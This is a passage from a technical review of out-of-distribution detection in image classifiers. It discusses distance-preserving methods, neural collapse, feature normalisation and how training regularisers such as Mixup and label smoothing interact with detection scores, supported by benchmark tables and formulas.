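| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5 | 82.0 | 86.6 |
| Ensemble | 93.7 | 75.8 | 85.0 |
| DUQ | 84.3 | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| SNGP | 92.5 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| DDU | 66.3 | 63.8 | 67.3 |

On SVHN, DDU is more than 30 points below the figure Mukhoti and colleagues reported. The networks tested here were much less accurate, at 88.4% instead of 96.0%, which may account for part of the difference. If so, DDU depends heavily on how well the network has been trained, which is a practical drawback. SNGP performed much better and was the best of these five at detecting CIFAR-100.

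Postels and colleagues were mainly concerned with the last column. A good uncertainty estimate should also reveal when damaged images of trained classes cause mistakes. Plain softmax entropy scored 78.2% on this task, well above DDU, and SNGP was the only distance-preserving method to beat it. In another test, the network had to label every pixel in simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain. DDU scored 46.7%, slightly worse than chance, while softmax entropy scored 85.4%.

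Postels and colleagues explain that features contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. A blurred photograph of a dog may lie far from the training data even though the network still recognises the dog, so a density score flags a correct prediction. This criticism is partly unfair to DDU, which keeps softmax entropy as a second measure for ambiguous inputs. It is more serious for full-spectrum detection with a single score, which must accept a snowy photograph of a trained class and reject a new class.

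They also varied the strength of each constraint. If these methods work because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should give better uncertainty estimates. On rotated handwritten digits, a stronger penalty made DUQ's estimates worse, with a correlation of −0.83, and the relationship was weaker for SNGP and DDU. Detection performance didn't closely follow the strength of the constraint either. These tests used small fully connected networks, so the results may not carry over to large image classifiers. The result is less surprising for spectral normalisation, given the coefficients above, because changing $c$ from one value above 1 to another never creates a lower limit.

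A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describes these methods as attractive when predictions must be fast, but repeats the earlier warning that their reliability is sensitive to the choice of network and training.

### Charpentier and colleagues on residual connections

Charpentier and colleagues varied the constraint in stages, which the earlier papers had not done. They trained DUE and NatPN on three versions of the same network design: without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. They measured OOD detection, as well as accuracy on shifted versions of the trained classes.

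On artificial data, the constraint prevented feature collapse, but Charpentier and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the residual connections. When they loosened the cap on the weights, the network behaved like one with residual connections alone. This makes sense because a residual connection passes the input along unless the branch cancels it. An ordinary ResNet therefore already has most of the protection without spectral normalisation.

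On real images, the full constraint sometimes improved detection for networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. It did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images. The gains also varied between OOD sets.

The constraint reduced accuracy under distribution shift. In one test, the training digits were colourless and the test digits were coloured. A constrained network has to represent colour in its features, but it could not learn from colourless digits that colour is irrelevant, and its accuracy on the coloured digits fell. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task may introduce spurious correlations. Sensitivity that could help a network detect unfamiliar inputs can therefore also make it worse at recognising familiar ones.

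They also tried another remedy for collapse, training the network to reconstruct its input from its features. This gave small gains on MNIST and none on CIFAR-100, and it didn't prevent collapse on artificial data. Postels and colleagues had found that the method's uncertainty estimates improved when it was applied more strongly, but they also used digits.

Better training data made a clearer difference. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, DUE's average AUROC over five OOD sets was 81.7% when the network was pretrained on CIFAR-100 alone and 90.2% when it was pretrained on ImageNet. Some of the OOD images may have been more familiar to a network that had seen ImageNet's everyday photographs. But AUROC also rose from 78.8% to 92.2% on house numbers, which have little in common with most of ImageNet.

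### Pixel distance as a measure of meaning

Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz network would preserve the wrong distances if the distance between inputs doesn't reflect what the images show. Spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between pixel values, and Postels and colleagues suspect that this is why stronger constraints didn't improve detection.

In a 32-by-32 colour photograph of a dog, with pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. Changing each of the 192 values in an 8-by-8 patch over the dog's face by 0.3 moves the image only $0.3 \times \sqrt{192} \approx 4.2$, although this could be enough to turn the face into that of another animal. With features that preserved these distances exactly, the brightened photograph would count as more unusual than the one with the altered face.

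Preserving distances should matter most for near-OOD detection, where a new class may differ from a trained one in a few small details. The gains in the DDU table fit this only loosely, because the largest was on SVHN, although Tiny ImageNet also improved by more than two points.

A defender of the constraint can reply that it lets distances change as long as no difference disappears. Within wide limits, a network can still learn to exaggerate the dog's face and play down the brightness. But wide limits guarantee little. If $K_L$ is close to zero, the features of two different animals may be almost identical. Tightening the limits until $K_L$ and $K_U$ are both close to 1 makes the features inherit the geometry of the pixels.

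Franchi and colleagues add that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity in high-dimensional spaces, where most points are almost equally far apart. They drop the constraint on the network and add a layer that compares an input's features with prototypes, which are learned reference vectors. Extra loss terms keep the prototypes apart and tie them to the network's errors. The method kept the features of the two classes apart on the two moons dataset, but it doesn't guarantee that different inputs have different features, as a true lower limit would.

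The objection to pixel distance is weaker when each input is a short list of meaningful measurements, because distances between such inputs are easier to interpret than distances between photographs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on records from a health programme for infants, to predict how much each child would benefit from treatment. The model could refer 10% of the cases to an expert. Its error on the remaining cases was 0.48 when it referred the most uncertain ones, compared with 0.91 when it referred cases at random. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14 respectively. The comparison doesn't include DUE without its constraint, so the constraint's share of the improvement is unknown.

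## The view that features must form compact class clusters

Some researchers want the network to erase most differences between images of the same class, so that all dogs land in one small region of feature space and all trucks in another. They argue that tight clusters leave most of the space empty, so an unfamiliar image that lands in the empty part is far from all the training data and can be detected by a score. Supporters of distance preservation, by contrast, want different inputs to keep different features.

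The argument also depends on outliers staying outside the clusters as training tightens them, which a smaller cluster volume doesn't guarantee. Volume does fall quickly in high dimensions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and if a ball-shaped cluster in 512 dimensions shrinks to 90% of its radius, its volume falls to $0.9^{512}$ of the original, or about $4 \times 10^{-24}$. But outliers don't land at random. The weights that send every dog to one place also process a picture of a bear, and they may put it in the dog cluster however small that cluster is.

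### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho found in 2020 that classifiers form such clusters on their own if training continues long after they classify every training image correctly. They called this neural collapse. It differs from feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar input gets the same features as a familiar one.

Neural collapse has four properties, of which two describe the clusters themselves. The spread within each class shrinks towards zero (NC1). A common measure compares this spread with the gaps between classes:

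$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features around their own class mean, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalised matrix inverse. With a single feature and two classes centred at −2 and 2, each with variance 1, the between-class variance is 4 and NC1 is (1/4)/2 = 0.125. Lower values mean tighter clusters. Doubling every feature leaves NC1 unchanged, so it measures tightness relative to the distances between class means.

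The class means, measured from the overall mean, also approach equal lengths and equal angles (NC2). The angles are as wide as possible, with

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

This gives angles of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Mathematicians call the arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. The other two properties are that the final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean (NC3), and that the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean (NC4).

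*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites proofs that, under mild conditions, this arrangement minimises the ordinary classification loss. Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the pattern starts to appear earlier in many kinds of network.

### Where unfamiliar inputs land

*NECO* (2023) reports that the features of OOD images become more nearly perpendicular to the class means as training proceeds. That would make OOD images easy to detect, because a feature vector perpendicular to all the class means would give every class the same probability. This follows if each class's weight vector is a multiple of its class mean, since every logit is then zero, ignoring bias terms.

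Outliers may also have short feature vectors, which again produce small logits. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with only two features and plotted them. The features of the outliers, which were house-number images from SVHN, gathered near the origin.

House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, though. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) object in *BootOOD* that near-OOD images may lie between the directions of the trained classes, not at right angles to them. In their near-OOD tests, the NECO score had an AUROC of 91.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 47.9% on CIFAR-100, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

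### Normalised features

The first study to link neural collapse to OOD detection, by its own account, was Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A journal published it in 2023 under a new title, which begins *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization*. The method divides each feature vector by its length before the final layer:

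$$z_{\text{norm}} = \frac{z}{\max(\lVert z\rVert_2,\, \varepsilon)}$$

For example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. All vectors have length one from the start of training, so the classifier can separate classes only by direction. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) likewise found that normalised features spread more evenly over the sphere.

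Haas and colleagues added this step to the networks used for DDU and kept DDU's density score. They trained on CIFAR-10, used SVHN as the OOD set and repeated each experiment with 15 random initialisations. The standard recipe trains for 350 epochs (passes through the training data). With normalised features, a ResNet-18 had a higher average AUROC after only 60 epochs than the standard recipe achieved, but its accuracy was 0.8 points lower. After 100 epochs, a ResNet-50 with normalised features was within one point of the standard AUROC and had higher accuracy.

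The worst of the 15 networks gained more, 4.7 points for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for ResNet-50. This matters to anyone who trains a single network and can't tell whether it is one of the worst.

After 60 epochs, most measures of collapse were about ten times lower with normalisation than without, but this doesn't prove that collapse improved detection. In standard networks, wider class angles were associated with higher AUROC throughout training, and the correlation between deviation from equal angles and AUROC was −0.89. Much of this correlation could arise because networks get better at everything as they train. It disappeared between epochs 150 and 350, although the weakest networks seemed to improve.

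### A second explanation for the same method

The same three researchers explained normalisation differently in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023). Their detection score is the length of an input's feature vector before normalisation, and inputs with longer vectors are treated as more familiar.

Changing a vector's length doesn't change its normalised version, so it doesn't change the loss. The gradient therefore has no component along the vector, so a step against the gradient moves the vector sideways. By Pythagoras' theorem, a sideways step of length 1 extends a vector of length 3 to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Haas and colleagues found that the images whose features changed most during training ended up with the longest vectors. They suggest that common visual features receive the most updates, which would make length a sign of familiarity,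 but they leave a causal test to future work.

Without normalisation, neural collapse pushes the vectors towards equal lengths and removes the information their lengths carry. On this account, normalisation helps because it protects the lengths from collapse. Haas and colleagues say that their method doesn't need collapse. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with vector length as the score.

| Trained on | Network | OOD set | Not normalised | Normalised |
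|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | SVHN | 77.8 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt | CIFAR-100 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 73.2 | 77.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | SVHN | 68.5 | 85.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 66.2 | 64.8 |

The gains are largest on SVHN. For the network trained on Tiny ImageNet, detection of CIFAR-100 got slightly worse and accuracy fell from 52.5% to 49.1%. The comparison also overstates the method's advantage, because length is a poor score for an ordinary network. Mukhoti and colleagues reached 89.4% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with plain softmax entropy, though on a larger network.

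Extending training to 350 epochs, which should tighten the clusters further, lowered the AUROC of the normalised CIFAR-10 ResNets in five of six comparisons. For ResNet-50 on SVHN, the AUROC fell from 98.6% to 96.1%.

However, the 2023 explanation can't account for the 2022 results. The 2022 method also normalised features at test time, so every vector had length one before the density score was computed. Compact, well-separated clusters remain a possible cause of those gains.

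### Collapse in one part of the network

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, resist collapse in a network's encoder and encourage it in its projector. The encoder, the main body of the network, turns the image into features. The projector, made of two further layers, transforms those features before the final layer classifies them. The aim is for the encoder's features to stay varied enough for other tasks to reuse, and for the projector's to form tight clusters for detection.

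To keep the encoder's features apart, they add a penalty based on nearest neighbours:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\Big(\min_{i \ne n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert_2\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of images in a training batch and $\bar z_n$ is the encoder's feature vector for image $n$, scaled to length one. An image adds 0.69 to the sum if its nearest neighbour is at distance 0.5, and 4.6 if the distance is 0.01. The penalty grows without limit as two vectors merge. Harun and colleagues derive the penalty from entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and falls to minus infinity when every class shrinks to a point.

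The projector's weights are set to the simplex arrangement and never trained, and its output is normalised. Training also uses label smoothing, which tightens the clusters further.

The networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight OOD datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft. Detection error is FPR95 with the energy score. Transfer error is the error rate of a small classifier trained on the frozen features to recognise the classes of each OOD dataset. Both errors are in per cent.

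| Network | Features from | NC1 | Transfer error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG-17 | projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18 | projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In all three networks, the projector has tighter clusters and detects outliers better, but its features are much less useful for learning new classes.

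Networks without any of these mechanisms had an FPR95 of 94.9% (VGG-17), 97.4% (ResNet-18) and 90.2% (ViT-Tiny). A random score gives 95%, so two of the three baselines were no better than guessing at this threshold. Label smoothing may have weakened these baselines, since the energy score depends on the logits. Even the best network in the table accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images as in-distribution.

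The ablations show that compactness alone doesn't determine how well these networks detect outliers. Some results support the compactness argument. Replacing a trainable projector with the fixed one lowered NC1 from 0.50 to 0.39 and FPR95 from 74.0% to 65.1%. But a projector with one layer instead of two had slightly tighter clusters, with an NC1 of 0.38, and an FPR95 of 87.4%. A wider projector had the tightest clusters of all, with an NC1 of 0.32, but its FPR95 of 69.7% was still worse than the standard projector's. For ViT-Tiny, the full method improved detection although its clusters were looser than the baseline's (an NC1 of 2.75 against 2.47).

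### Synthetic outliers between the clusters

BootOOD trains the network on artificial outliers that it makes from ID features. Under neural collapse, all centred class means have the same length $m$. Mixing two of them in proportions $r$ and $1-r$ gives a vector of squared length

$$m^2\big[\,1 - 2r(1-r)(1-\cos\theta)\,\big]$$

Any mixture of different class means has a squared length below $m^2$, where $m$ is the length of one class mean. With ten classes, an even mixture of two means is about 67% as long as one class mean. A blend of "cat" and "dog" features is closer to the centre than either class. Wang and colleagues use such blends as stand-ins for near-OOD images.

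Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier until neural collapse appears, after roughly 70 epochs on CIFAR-10, 80 on CIFAR-100 and 100 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.
2. Track the centre of the ID features and their average distance from it.
3. Mix pairs of features from different classes.
4. Train a small extra component, the radius head, to assign the mixtures to shells inside the ID radius, and penalise any mixture whose distance from the centre misses its shell.
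5. Also penalise mixtures that point in the same direction as a class's weight vector.
6. Discard the radius head and use an ordinary detection score.

The algorithm picks the target shell at random for each mixture, so it is unclear what the radius head can learn about any particular one.

BootOOD's AUROC on near-OOD images was 92.4% for CIFAR-10, above NECO's 91.5% but below the 94.1% of Outlier Exposure, which trains on real outliers. It was 83.1% for CIFAR-100, compared with 81.6% for the best post-hoc score, and 84.2% for the ImageNet subset, compared with 82.4% for LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

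Removing the first stage of training lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 2.6% and raised FPR95 by 9.7%, which suggests that the method benefits from clusters that have already formed. Removing the radius losses lowered AUROC by 4.2%.

These improvements don't show that outliers reliably end up closer to the centre. The CIFAR-10 result uses feature length as its score, but on CIFAR-100 the same score had an AUROC of 43.1%, so OOD images tended to have longer feature vectors than ID images. This conflicts with the paper's own plot of CIFAR-100 features, which Wang and colleagues describe as showing shorter vectors for OOD images. Their main results use softmax entropy for CIFAR-100 and MSP for the ImageNet subset. They say they chose each score on ID validation images, but measuring how well a score separates ID images from outliers requires outliers too.

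### When clusters absorb outliers

If a detector accepts any image whose features lie within a certain distance of a class mean, and that distance is set to include 95% of ID images, its FPR95 is the share of outliers that also fall within that distance. Tightening the clusters helps if it lowers this share. NC1 doesn't measure this because it is computed only from ID images.

Mukhoti and colleagues apply similar reasoning to density scores. An outlier with the same features as an ID image must also have the same density, so if the densities of the two groups don't overlap, none of the tested outliers has the same features as an ID image. Overlap doesn't prove that any of them do, since different points in feature space can have equal density.

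The aircraft test by Rabin and colleagues is close to a direct check because it used distance to the nearest class mean. Label smoothing made detection worse in this test, as would be expected if unknown aircraft fell into the clusters of known ones.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class, harmed out-of-distribution detection. The paper's preferred detector uses normalised features, which encourage early collapse, but doesn't explicitly force the clusters to be compact. Detection may therefore depend as much on how a network reaches compact clusters as on how compact they are.

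Collapse could also make outliers harder to detect by reducing the number of directions in which features vary. With ten classes, fully collapsed features vary in only nine directions, however many dimensions they have. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that this compression helps classification but makes detectors miss outliers with simple geometric structure.

### Compact clusters and preserved distances

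Taken literally, the two geometric views contradict each other. A bi-Lipschitz constraint with a positive lower bound keeps the features of any two different dog photographs apart, whereas complete neural collapse makes those features identical.

Weaker versions are compatible because they can apply to different pairs of images. Suppose two dogs and a bear are all at distance 10 from one another as inputs, and the network may shrink distances to a tenth or double them. It could place the dogs 1 apart and the bear almost 20 from both, making the dogs a compact class and the bear a visible outlier. But the same limits also allow it to place the bear 1 away from each dog. The ordinary classification loss does not favour the first arrangement, since no bear appears in training.

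Some successful methods combine the two ideas. In 2022, Haas and colleagues used DDU's spectral normalisation together with feature normalisation, and in an ablation the lowest average AUROC with feature normalisation was higher than the highest without it. Harun and colleagues apply the ideas to different layers, keeping the encoder's features varied and the projector's compact. When they added the entropy penalty to a VGG-17's encoder, detection from the projector's features improved slightly, with FPR95 falling from 67.5% to 65.1%. Varied encoder features can help only if the projector preserves the differences needed for detection.

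## How far the effect depends on the detection score

Label smoothing made detection worse in some of the experiments above and better in others. The choice of detection score may explain the difference, since most of the harm appeared with confidence scores and most of the benefit with distance scores. But those experiments also differed in their networks, training sets and OOD sets. To isolate the role of the score, researchers have to apply many scores to networks that differ only in their training.

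### The belief that accurate classifiers detect better

Researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier is also a better detector. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) describe the usual reasoning in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*. A network that clearly separates the classes it was trained on should also separate unfamiliar inputs from all of them. If so, any regulariser that raises accuracy should also improve detection.

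Krumpl and colleagues trace the assumption to several earlier studies. Vaze, Han and colleagues (*Open-Set Recognition*, 2022) found a significant correlation between accuracy on the trained classes and the ability to reject new ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, found the same correlation across many pretrained networks, with MSP as the score.

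Both studies compared networks of different architectures. A larger or newer design might improve accuracy and detection independently, so the correlation doesn't show that training the same network better would improve both. Both studies also used mainly MSP and a few other simple scores. Krumpl and colleagues cite later work that found a negative correlation on large benchmarks, but that work examined a narrow set of networks in the context of training on outliers.

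### Fifty-six versions of one network

To remove the confound, Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One of the 56 networks is the baseline, trained with the original recipe. The others comprise 22 with various augmentations, 15 with adversarial training, ten with "improved" recipes that combine many techniques, seven with self-supervised or contrastive learning, and one with random filters that training leaves unchanged. Nobody had optimised any of them for OOD detection. (The conference abstract says 54 networks, but the paper's table lists 56.)

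Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 post-hoc scores to every network. Some scores have settings, such as ReAct's ceiling, whose default values suit ordinary training. They retuned these settings on validation images that included outliers to keep the comparison fair.

The eight OOD sets fall into four groups. The near and far groups contain photographs, as in OpenOOD. An "extreme" group contains handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and a "synthetic" group contains artificial images that test for particular weaknesses, such as a failure to detect a broken sensor.

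The main analysis uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For networks up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.19%, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. For networks from that accuracy upwards it was −0.08, and for all the networks together it was 0.04. AUROC therefore tended to rise with accuracy and then fall slightly. The same pattern appeared in all four groups of OOD sets, and it was reversed for FPR95.

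Most of the networks on the rising side are adversarially trained, so the rise may reflect that kind of training more than accuracy in general. On the other side, a correlation of −0.08 is too weak to predict how well a particular network will detect outliers, but the more accurate networks did worse than the baseline more often than it suggests. Of the 26 networks with higher accuracy than the baseline, 24 had a lower average AUROC, including all ten with improved recipes.

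The correlation is weak partly because networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. One of the improved recipes reached an accuracy of 79.9% and an average AUROC of 86.7%, while another reached 80.2% accuracy but an average AUROC of 75.7%.

### Why accuracy matters more for some scores

A more accurate classifier could improve detection simply because detectors do worse on images that the classifier gets wrong. A misclassified image of a dog often receives low confidence, so MSP may rank it below an image of an unfamiliar object. A network that makes fewer such mistakes therefore has a higher AUROC.

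This effect can be calculated. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy, $A_c$ the AUROC for correctly classified ID images against OOD images, and $A_w$ the AUROC for wrongly classified ones. A fraction $a$ of all ID–OOD pairs contains a correctly classified image, so

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_c + (1-a)\,A_w$$

Krumpl and colleagues measured both parts for every score. Their summary figures for three scores, in per cent:

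| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Wrong ID against OOD | Correct against wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| Gram matrices | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

If $A_c$ and $A_w$ stay the same, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.23 points to the AUROC of MSP, 0.05 to that of the nearest-neighbour score and almost nothing to that of Gram matrices, which treat right and wrong predictions alike (50.03% in the last column). Some of the correlation in the older studies could therefore come from their reliance on MSP. But raising accuracy from 70% to 76% would add only about 1.4 points to MSP's AUROC.

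Krumpl and colleagues use this split to examine a claim in *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), a study by Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund of how wrong training labels affect detection. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the study found a strong correlation between accuracy and detection performance, almost entirely due to correctly classified images. It suggested that detectors separate those images from OOD ones but often confuse misclassified images with OOD ones.

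With the architecture fixed, the correlation was weak or not significant for correctly classified images, wrongly classified images and all images combined. Krumpl and colleagues point out that the label-noise study varied both the architecture and the training data. Its networks also had low to ordinary accuracy, the range in which Krumpl and colleagues found a rise.

Detectors do more than spot classification errors. On the baseline network, all 21 scores separated even misclassified ID images from OOD images significantly better than chance. Across the networks, the AUROC was about ten points lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, but networks and scores that did well on one group generally did well on the other.

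Networks trained with Mixup or CutMix were an exception, with almost no gap between the two groups. This could be because softened labels remove some of the extra confidence that correct predictions normally have, an effect Xia and colleagues found with label smoothing. If so, the gap closed because detection got worse on correctly classified images.

### Mixup, CutMix and other regularisers on ImageNet

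The table shows the networks most relevant to the earlier sections. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all 21 scores and eight OOD sets, and all figures are in per cent. TorchVision 2 is the newer training recipe from TorchVision, a widely used library of pretrained networks. It combines Mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a moving average of the weights.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR95 |
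|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2 | 3.6 | 89.1 | 42.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 | 40.8 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 2.9 | 88.1 | 45.9 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4 | 1.5 | 88.1 | 44.6 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2 | 2.2 | 87.3 | 46.5 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 | 52.9 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 | 58.9 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 | 62.9 |

Every regulariser in the table raised accuracy, but only AugMix also raised the average AUROC, by less than one point. Krumpl and colleagues report standard deviations of seven to 12 points for these AUROCs, but those measure the spread across scores and OOD sets, not how much the result would change if someone trained the same network again. Another network gives a rough estimate of that variation. It was adversarially trained with perturbations of size zero, which amounts to ordinary training, and its average AUROC was within 0.2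 points of the baseline's. By that standard, the losses from Mixup and CutMix are far too large to be chance, while AugMix's gain is less certain.

These averages agree with some earlier results and conflict with others. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that Mixup lowered AUROC on ImageNet and AugMix raised it. But they reported a gain for PixMix, whereas here it lowers AUROC by one or two points, perhaps because computer-generated patterns raised their average. RegMixup beats Mixup by four points, as Pinto and colleagues would expect, but does slightly worse than ordinary training, unlike in their experiments. CutMix lowers AUROC by more than nine points here, although it greatly improved detection on CIFAR-100 in Chun and colleagues' experiment.

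The networks with the lowest AUROC in the table also have the worst calibration, but over all 56 networks the correlation between calibration error and AUROC is weak (−0.17). Krumpl and colleagues found little or no correlation within the groups trained with augmentations or improved recipes. Calibration therefore seems to be an unreliable warning sign of low AUROC.

### The match between network and score

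An average over 21 scores can hide large differences between them. Krumpl and colleagues measured these differences with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among the factors that may cause it. It separates the effect of each factor alone from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

Suppose network A has an AUROC of 90% with one detection score and 80% with another, while network B has 80% with the first and 90% with the second. Both networks average 85%, and so do both scores, so neither factor has any effect alone. All the variation comes from which score is used with which network.

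In the actual data, the shares of variance were:

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Group of OOD sets | 34.22 |
| Network × score | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Three-way interaction | 8.66 |
| Score | 7.08 |
| Score × group | 5.30 |
| Network × group | 3.39 |
| Unexplained | 10.62 |

The interaction of network and score explains more than the separate shares of the network and the score added together. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most scores do poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third. It stayed at 16% or higher when they left out any other group of sets.

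These percentages depend on the choice of networks, and a collection with fewer unusual recipes would probably show a smaller interaction. Still, the result means that a benchmark based on a single network can't establish which score is best, and a test with a single score can't establish whether a regulariser harms detection in general.

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 scores on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15, but it and ReAct showed some of the steepest declines as accuracy rose above the baseline. Gram matrices had an average rank of 6.54 and lost only 1.7 points of AUROC relative to the baseline network. fDBD, which uses distance to the decision boundary, was similarly stable, losing 2.2 points.

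Gram matrices performed surprisingly well, given that they were among the weakest scores in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation that follows the original method and draws on intermediate layers, so the earlier result may reflect a flaw in the benchmark's code more than a flaw in the method.

### Compressed features and the failure of ReAct

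To find out why some scores fail, Krumpl and colleagues examined the penultimate features of four networks: the baseline, Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2. They measured the total variance of the features, their average length, and the share of activations close to zero (below 0.001). They also computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the features really use. If $v_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the standard formula is

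$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If one direction has 95% of the variance, the ratio falls to 1.1.

With Mixup, the features had less variance, shorter vectors and a lower participation ratio than in the baseline. CutMix reduced the variance and vector length further and made the features somewhat sparser. TorchVision 2 had by far the strongest effect, increasing the share of near-zero activations more than a hundredfold.

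The largest logits also fell into a narrower range, and those for ID and OOD images overlapped more. The table shows FPR95 in per cent for the maximum logit, which uses the largest logit as the score, and for ReAct. The maximum-logit figures are for iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs.

| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 57.7 | 40.5 |
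| CutMix | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

On the baseline network, ReAct, which clips activations, makes just over half as many errors as the plain maximum logit. On TorchVision 2 it does worse than the maximum logit, and its error rate is close to the 95% expected from guessing. Whether clipping appears to help or harm detection therefore depends on which network is tested.

ReAct relies on a pattern seen in ordinary networks, where ID images produce fairly constant average activations and OOD images produce lower but more variable ones. Clipping the highest activations removes many of the spikes that would otherwise give OOD images large logits. Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 progressively change that pattern, so the clipping no longer has the intended effect.

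Sparse features could cause a similar problem for SCALE, which uses the ratio of an input's total activation to its largest activations. Suppose "largest" means the top 15%, and only 10% of the units are active for any image. The top 15% then contain all the activity, so the ratio is 1 for every input. SCALE therefore multiplies every input's features by the same factor, $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and can't distinguish concentrated from spread-out activity. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a score can depend on how sparse the features normally are.

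Distance and statistics scores depend less on the size of the activations. The nearest-neighbour score scales every feature vector to length one, so halving all the features doesn't change the score. The Gram matrix score compares a test image's Gram matrices with ranges from the training images in the same network, which would also have smaller activations.

Krumpl and colleagues' four networks differ in more than compression, so the evidence for the explanation is partly correlational. Compression also doesn't always harm detection. Harun and colleagues got better results from the projector's tighter clusters, even with the energy score.

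### Label smoothing and Mixup in the final layer

TorchVision 2 combines so many techniques that we can't tell from its poor result which of them is responsible. Xiong and colleagues investigated this after noticing that the library's newer ResNet-50 was four points more accurate than the older one but had an AUROC 12 points lower, a drop larger than the gain from most new detection scores. They found similar declines in several other network designs.

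They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the 200-class ImageNet subset, adding one ingredient of the new recipe at a time. With the maximum logit as the score, label smoothing and Mixup each lowered AUROC substantially. Random erasing, which blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment, which applies random image edits, alter only the image and had little effect. Longer training, a different weight decay and a moving average of the weights also made little difference. The substantial harm therefore came only from the techniques that soften the labels.

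With a nearest-neighbour score, no ingredient changed AUROC by more than about one point. The networks, training data and OOD sets were the same as before, so this is direct evidence that the harm from label smoothing and Mixup depends on the score. The result doesn't reproduce the large gains that Bahri and colleagues and Rabin and colleagues found with distance scores, perhaps because those gains were measured against weaker baselines.

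Xiong and colleagues also measured whether the top logit falls more for ID images than for OOD images, which earlier explanations had left open. Label smoothing and Mixup reduced it by a larger percentage for ID images. The image-only augmentations barely changed it for either group.

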